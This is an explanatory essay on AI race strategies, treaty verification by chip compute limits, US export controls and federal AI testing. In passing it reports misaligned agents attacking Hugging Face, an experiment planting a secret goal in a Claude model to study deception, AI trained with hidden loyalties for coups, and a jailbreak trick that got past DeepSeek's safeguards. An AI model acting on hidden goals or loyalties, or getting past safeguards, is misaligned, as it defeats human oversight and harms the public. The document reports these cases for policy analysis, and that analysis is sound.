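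The argument about regulation has the weakest evidence. Much of the research on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental law, and carmakers had years to learn to make cleaner cars. Leads in AI last for months, so a rule that delayed a model by six months could cost its developer much more.

If rivals catch up within months by copying American models, the United States gains little lasting security from removing safeguards, as Abiri says. But in that case American safeguards also protect the country only briefly, because foreign developers will soon have equally dangerous models and may release them without safeguards. A country in that position needs agreements with its rivals, and defences against systems it doesn't control, more than a slightly longer lead.

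## Stop, slow down together, or lead: the strategies effective altruists defend

Effective altruists who think a race makes AI more dangerous disagree about what to do. Some want every country to stop building more powerful systems, and some want the leading companies to slow down together. Others want careful developers to stay in front so that they have time to make their systems safe. Which strategy people favor depends mainly on how hard they think alignment is and whether they expect rivals to keep an agreement. Many of the best-known advocates of each strategy are not effective altruists.

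### Stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares, who both come from the rationalist movement, want a worldwide ban. They want governments to be ready, as a last resort, to bomb a data centre that breaks it. They support a ban because they think it makes no difference who wins the race. They believe that two years of extra work would still leave the risk close to 100 percent, so the leader would only be the first to cause the disaster. Someone who believes that the same work would cut the risk from 50 to 5 percent has good reason to want a two-year lead.

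Others support a ban for less drastic reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Someone could sign because they think developers should have to show that their systems are safe before building them, even if they don't think catastrophe is likely. The statement leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how governments would enforce the ban.

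In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, neither of them an effective altruist, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

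The first half of the definition is so broad that a court might apply it to models already on sale. The bill would also bind American companies before any foreign government had agreed to a similar ban, although it would make an international ban a goal of American policy.

Some campaigners ask only for a mutual pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) describes a March protest in San Francisco whose organisers wanted each AI company to promise to stop if every other company in the world did the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had informally agreed to something like this, and Anthropic had expressed interest without committing. Scott Alexander, the effective altruist who writes the blog, thought the request reasonable but unlikely to succeed. A few weeks later, in *Open Thread 427* (2026), he complained that debates about a pause rarely get past the false claim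 that it has to be unilateral.

The pause movement is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the March protest. One speaker was Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI and once worked at Rethink Priorities. In April, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public forum, and the group condemned the attack and all other violence.

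### How inspectors would check a ban

Few governments would accept a ban unless they could detect cheating. Most plans for detecting it rely on chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity.

Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, governments would register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and would keep these chips at sites that inspectors could visit. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that many, by Epoch AI's estimate.

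The limit on unregistered chips follows from the limit on training. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the number of seconds that a hidden cluster would need to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

Sixteen chips would need about five years, 1,000 chips about a month, and 100,000 chips about seven hours. A handful of unregistered chips is therefore little threat, but a warehouse with 1,000 smuggled chips is a serious breach, and it would use only about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but finding the millions already sold would be harder.

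Inspectors would also have to check how owners use their registered chips, since an owner could claim to be answering customers' questions while training a new model. Inspectors could require owners to keep records of their computations, and could then repeat a random sample on trusted machines. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because large training runs need fast ones. These checks work less well on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Companies and armed forces would also resist inspections that might expose their secrets.

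Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If this continued for five years, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes about 180 times as many today. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

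Arms control has a mixed record. Inspections have helped keep most countries from building nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which went undetected partly because the convention didn't provide for inspectors. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but a hidden copy of a finished AI model is at least as hard to find as a germ laboratory.

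Supporters of a ban reply that a government that cheated would endanger its own people too, and that a twenty-year delay would be valuable even if someone eventually broke the agreement. These arguments are convincing if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks. But if careful developers could probably make superintelligence safe, a poorly enforced ban might increase the risk by stopping them and leaving the work to a country that ignores both the treaty and the danger.

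### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted tools that would let developers slow down if necessary, but were not calling for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who were not necessarily effective altruists, numbered 1,324 according to Willison (2026) and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

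OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read AI newsletter and does not consider himself an effective altruist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he argued that governments had to prepare early, because in an emergency they might be unable to cooperate or might have to use much cruder methods.

Calls for an actual slowdown came in September. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) traces them partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Dario Amodei, who says he is not part of the effective altruism movement, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face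 had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice on when to pause follows similar reasoning. The table sets out Amodei's plan.

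| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts the access of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents | Require every frontier company to do this |
| Coordination among democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | Give legal support to agreements that companies can't safely make alone |
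| Global coordination | Follow whatever rules governments agree | Negotiate with China and other authoritarian states, and check that each side complies |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. The second step is harder because no company wants to slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma.

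Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might also prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause. American courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to delay products or limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to avoid competing on price to keep buildings safe. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem.

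The third step requires China to cooperate with a plan meant to keep it behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Amodei can reply that export controls let the United States slow down without trusting China, but the controls may still make an agreement harder to reach.

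On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. The first three cover risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two limit speed directly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't propose values for these thresholds. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

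If each new model helps to build its successor, a 60-day wait allows at most six steps a year and a 90-day wait allows four, however quickly AI does the research in between. The wait doesn't limit the size of each step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports an objection from Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might do in future, so approving models one at a time could legitimize dangerous work.

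Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes the investor Michael Burry, who called the plan self-serving because a slowdown protects the companies already ahead. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have made it harder for the government to block dangerous models.

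Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. A six-week delay is evidence of good faith from a company in a close race, but it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

### Leading in order to be careful

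Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, later ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, made an influential effective altruist case for leading in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). He compared AI developers to people crossing a minefield where one person's mistake can kill everyone. A careful developer has to move slowly enough to avoid the mines but quickly enough to get across before someone reckless sets one off. Once the careful developer has safe and powerful AI, it can use that AI to improve other developers' safety methods, detect dangerous projects and strengthen defences. Karnofsky thought developers also needed to share safety research, avoid races where they could, and help set up worldwide monitoring.

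A careful company at the frontier can also try out safety rules before governments know what to require. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risk. He wanted companies to adopt rough rules early and improve them through use, as they do with products. For example, a company might promise to add a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

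A company can weaken the rules it sets for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and said it might not pause unless it had a significant lead.

Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, partly because they thought safety researchers needed the most capable models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger's team set out to give a version of Anthropic's model Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and to see whether standard training would remove it. Such a test requires a model capable of deception. But a model slightly behind the best would often work just as well, so the experiment supports having access to advanced models more than being first.

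Amodei has another reason for wanting to lead, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says the method works to some extent from behind but admits that it works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

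Governments could follow the same strategy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly, protect its supply chain and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped this would isolate the most hostile governments until they preferred to cooperate. Anthropic later warned, in a policy paper about who would lead in AI in 2028, that if the United States failed to close the loopholes in its chip controls, China could catch up and authoritarian governments could use the best models to automate repression.

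Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and predicted that the American government would have to take charge of AI development. He expected AI that could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that private companies could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a few executives should not control something with such military power. He expected the government to bring the leading companies into a single secure project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once the United States and its allies were clearly going to win, they could offer China a share in the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous uses.

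Aschenbrenner came out of the effective altruism movement. He had worked for the Future Fund, a grantmaker run by effective altruists, and later for OpenAI's alignment team. He has since started an investment firm that bets on rapid AI progress, which gives him a financial interest in people believing his forecasts.

### Whether careful companies sped up the race

Anthropic's founders added another team, which usually increases the risk in Armstrong's model. Their example may also matter. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who said that if people as worried as Anthropic's staff are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic is well placed to deal with the problem, though he would prefer that nobody was moving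 towards superintelligence.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argued that a leading company encourages its competitors to copy its pace as well as its safety practices. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the safety practices are good enough, and he thinks Anthropic's are far from it. He also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators access to everything an employee can see.

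Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its stated caution. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the remark "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic had also made costly decisions in favor of caution, including delaying a powerful model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and blocking many biology questions that might help someone build a weapon.

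Neither list shows what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. The company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This suggests that Anthropic did not start the commercial race and that holding its chatbot back did little to stop the race. Anthropic's effect on the race is probably larger now, because it is one of the two leading developers and OpenAI has to keep up with it.

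### Who would control a national project

A single national project would end the race between American companies, but it would also concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this could be dangerous even if alignment succeeded. They and William MacAskill work at Forethought, a research group closely connected to effective altruism.

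People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to help. A leader with sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer of them. Developers might build systems that openly obey one person, or secretly train a loyalty into systems that the army and government then adopt. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking and weapons design. This last danger is greatest if advanced AI development is concentrated in a single project, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist with.

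Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. Aschenbrenner answers that elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command are safer than the head of a company. But if a president controlled the project, the officials meant to check the president's power might depend on AI that the president's staff had built, so the safeguards would need to be in place before the project began.

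Companies can also misuse power. An Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times reports a fear that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. This objection applies to any strategy that depends on the right people staying ahead in AI.

Foreign governments might not let such a project finish. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage it, as the United States would sabotage a Chinese one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and has said that an 80,000 Hours programme led him into the field, but he denies being an advocate of effective altruism. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, are not effective altruists.

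They expect sabotage to begin with spying and secret cyberattacks, then escalate to attacks on power plants or data centres if these fail. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think governments can use it to prevent a reckless bid for dominance. They still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces.

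The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak partly because a government can see a missile launch but may not know how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. It could attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Developers can also spread their work over many sites and keep copies of their models. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make their warnings clear and to keep data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the harm from an attack but would not help a government decide when to launch one. Players in Intelligence Rising often used force against a rival that was about to win, so Aschenbrenner's supporters need to explain how an American project would survive long enough to use its lead.

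### Pressing companies to stop, or keeping the careful ones ahead

Late in 2026 Scott Alexander and several other writers debated whether to tell AI companies and their employees simply to stop. Alexander called this strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Its supporters say a company that understands the danger should stop even if its competitors continue, and that its employees should resign. They apply the same reasoning to countries and say the United States should restrict AI even if China does not.

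In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz sets out Alexander's argument and rejects much of it. Alexander wants a global pause but doesn't expect one, so he thinks careful people should also prepare for the race to continue. He argues that if they all resign, less careful people will build the most powerful systems.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He denies that moderate pressure would do the harm Alexander fears, since resignations can also make the remaining companies and the public take the danger more seriously. Coxon's resignation partly supports this view, because it helped prompt September's calls for a slowdown. Mowshowitz also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if someone else would otherwise build it.

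Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, and thinks a very well-run effort without a global pause would have at least a 90 percent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Suppose, for example, that AI goes well 95 percent of the time if there is a global pause, and that a campaign pressing companies to stop raises the chance of a pause from 10 to 15 percent. Suppose also that the campaign drives some careful people out of the industry, which lowers the chance that AI goes well without a pause. If that chance falls from 75 to 70 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 77 to 74 percent. If it falls from 10 to 8 percent, the overall chance rises from 18.5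 to 21 percent. An optimist about alignment should therefore oppose the campaign and a pessimist should support it, even if they agree about its effect on the chance of a pause.

David Sacks, a leading opponent of AI regulation, made a demand similar to the SURA campaigners' when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He was also objecting to special regulatory treatment for the two companies, whereas most SURA supporters want governments to act too.

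The strategies differ in how well they fit the aim of national AI leadership.

| Strategy | What a supporter needs to believe | Fit with national AI leadership |
|---|---|---|
| International ban | Alignment is very unlikely to succeed in time, and inspectors would catch most cheating | Poor: the United States would give up its lead in the most powerful systems, though it could still compete in narrower ones |
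| Slowing down together | One or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, and the leading companies would obey a common rule | Partial: the United States could keep its lead if China also slowed down or remained far enough behind |
| Keeping careful companies ahead | A modest lead is enough for alignment, and these companies will stay careful under pressure | Good, until a company decides to use its lead to slow down |
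| Single government project | Superintelligence is near, only a government can protect it, and neither sabotage nor a coup will follow | Close on the aim of beating China, but poor on private competition and light regulation |

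## Chips, data centres and regulation: where they support national policy and where they oppose it

Many effective altruists want stricter limits on chip exports than the Trump administration does, to protect the United States' lead. They have also fought the administration over state regulation, but have said comparatively little about data centres and power stations. They tend to support measures that slow rivals or help detect dangerous models, but not measures that only speed up American companies.

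### How chip controls work

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that grants export licences. Since then, a chip has generally needed one if its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800. The score is

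trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying that figure by 8 gives a score of about 15,800. The original rule also covered how quickly chips could exchange data, and Nvidia complied by selling China versions of its best chips with slower connections. After the 2023 update ended this, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400.

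Security officials wanted the controls because they expected China's armed forces to use AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that many effective altruists share this worry and also worry that China puts few safety limits on AI research. The controls also appeal to people who want to govern AI in general. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains that governments can count chips and block their sale, which they can't do with ideas or data. Heim worked at the time at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A government that tracks chips to keep them out of China could later use the same records to check an international pause, so supporters of American leadership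 and supporters of a ban can both want the tracking.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the chip in China. That December, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, and it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the government's measure of chip performance.

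The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau used to presume it would refuse such applications, but now considers each one separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit the number of these chips a company can send to China and Macau to half the number it ships to American users, and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

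By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for buyers with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two companies had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) puts the internet company Tencent's share at 150,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, Tencent's chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. Several American laws and bills use that amount of training computation as the threshold for regulating a model.

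Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, while a ban would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own anyway. David Sacks also supported sales of all but the newest generation of chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings that China is only three to six months behind and that regulation could make the United States lose its lead, since selling China hundreds of thousands of chips could also endanger so small a lead.

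China's government kept most of the chips out. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports. A government that refuses the chips is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on them, which weakens Nvidia's case. Because so many chips were kept out, the export approvals also probably gave China much less computing power than the totals suggest.

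### The controls at the end of 2026

American policy tightened in November because of a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned but returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Meanwhile, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China.

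Chinese developers could use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in other countries. Export controls had largely missed this practice until the Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to obtain a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Chinese firms can still rent enough computing power for ordinary business but not for frontier training, unless they can split the work between data centres without regulators noticing the link. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and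 Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older chips were necessary. Congressional leaders disagreed and attached three bills to the annual defence package, which both houses still had to pass in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, explains what they would do:

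- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described the ban as permanent a few days earlier.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the chip-making tools that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with their governments.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of tracking their location or the stock they belong to.

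Risk-focused researchers have developed chip tracking more than any other measure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that began inside Rethink Priorities, published a design in 2024. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but in late November Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

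A fourth bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the previous year's defence package. Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia during Huang's absence, said in November that orders for the company's newest chips exceeded supply by so much that the remote-access rule would not reduce its total revenue. Sam Altman, by contrast, had argued that American companies didn't lack chips.

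If she is right, export controls mostly redirect chips from China to American companies and their allies. People who mainly fear China should welcome this. Those who mainly fear a race between American companies face a trade-off, because the controls extend the US lead but also give those companies more computing power.

### Whether effective altruists inflamed tension with China

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames the movement for the 2022 controls. It focuses on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy funded. People from CSET had written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI, and some later held senior White House posts from which they could shape the rules. The article accuses effective altruists of making relations between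 the US and China more hostile by presenting AI as a new arms race.

There is good evidence that people close to the movement had influence. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later ran the research organisation RAND, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls. It's much less clear that the hostility to China came from effective altruists. Trump's first administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips made with American technology, and had pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Some people at CSET also warned against exaggerating the threat from China. Helen Toner, then its director of strategy, co-wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), which argued that the United States could regulate AI without letting China overtake it.

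The controls could add to the hostility, whoever started it. In Armstrong's race model, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If export controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the safety level stays at 0.5. Effective altruists who support the controls are betting that the lead grows proportionally faster than the hostility. China promised countermeasures after the November rule, but the two governments also agreed to talks about AI that autumn, so events so far don't show whether those supporters are right.

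Other critics make the opposite accusation. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin, who works for the tax-cutting campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, compares the movement to people who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. His evidence is that effective altruists value people in all countries equally and support rules that would slow American companies. Such rules could help China, which is the argument against slowing down alone. But Erwin doesn't name an effective altruist who wants China to win, and he doesn't mention the movement's support for chip controls, which Nvidia and the White House were then trying to loosen.

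### Data centres, power and permits

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats slow permits and scarce electricity as threats to American leadership. It tells agencies to exempt many data centres from full environmental review, offer them federal land and keep existing power stations open. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, quotes the plan's construction slogan, "Build, Baby, Build!", and notes a change of emphasis from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it.

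On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a broader permitting law that both parties had helped to write. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that the law gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. New data centres must pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply. The White House's economists estimated that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth, though such forecasts have often proved too high. According to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026), the main objections came from environmental groups and Indigenous tribes, who feared losing their say over projects near sacred sites.

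In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, launched a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, partly to remove obstacles to new housing and infrastructure. This support for building outside AI contrasts with Erwin's description of effective altruism as a "crusade against American tech and energy". Effective altruists find data centres harder to judge because they can't easily tell whether a new one adds to the world's computing power or only moves it.

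Suppose that factories make ten million advanced chips a year and that faster permits bring a million of them to Texas. If those million would otherwise have been used in the Persian Gulf, the permits don't change the number of chips in use worldwide, but if they would have sat in a warehouse for lack of electricity, the permits raise that number by a ninth, from nine million to ten million. The evidence is mixed. Kress's account of Nvidia's order book suggests that chips are scarcer than sites, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in.

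Chips that would run anyway are probably safer in the United States, where regulators can inspect them and foreign governments would find it harder to seize them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the largest clusters should not be in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which might steal the models or demand a share of control. But using chips that would otherwise stand idle lets companies build the next model sooner. Whether cheaper compute also makes developers more careful depends on conditions that Jensen and colleagues described but nobody has measured. Effective altruists therefore have a reason to support faster building if they want careful companies to stay ahead, and to oppose it if they want everybody to slow down.

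The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has received money from Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2024 that the government create special zones where AI companies could build data centres quickly if they met strict security standards. Both camps could support this because it would make theft harder, which protects the American lead, and would give officials some influence over the companies that most need watching.

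The administration's other large building project is the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order telling the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that propose and test ideas in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Much of this is close to what Bostrom and Buterin recommend, because specialised AI could deliver medicines and clean energy without a general superintelligence. But a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus, and general AI agents that can run experiments could speed up AI research too.

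### Testing models and protecting their weights

The Action Plan gave safety research more support than its language about winning suggested. Its priorities include national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The plan also includes research on controlling AI systems, as *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz disliked the plan's talk of a race but titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*.

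Much of this overlaps with what people at Open Philanthropy had wanted. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy there, published twelve tentative ideas for the American government. The Action Plan included milder forms of several, including public money for interpretability and evaluation research and a proposal to explore location checks on chips. It left out most of his compulsory measures, such as licences to train frontier models, required tests and a way to shut down large training runs quickly.

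The Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs most of the government's tests. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It checks whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also tests foreign models, which serves both safety and the competition with China. In September 2025 the center reported that the most secure model it had tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The administration saw this as a reason for companies to buy American. The result also mattered to people worried about misuse, because anyone could already download the DeepSeek model for free.

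The Action Plan gave the centre no power to stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in testing. The administration prefers this because a compulsory test could become a licence that delays every American model. Effective altruists who want mandatory tests reply that the company most likely to refuse a voluntary test is the one that most needs it. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed, so a useful programme has to contain the models while testing them.

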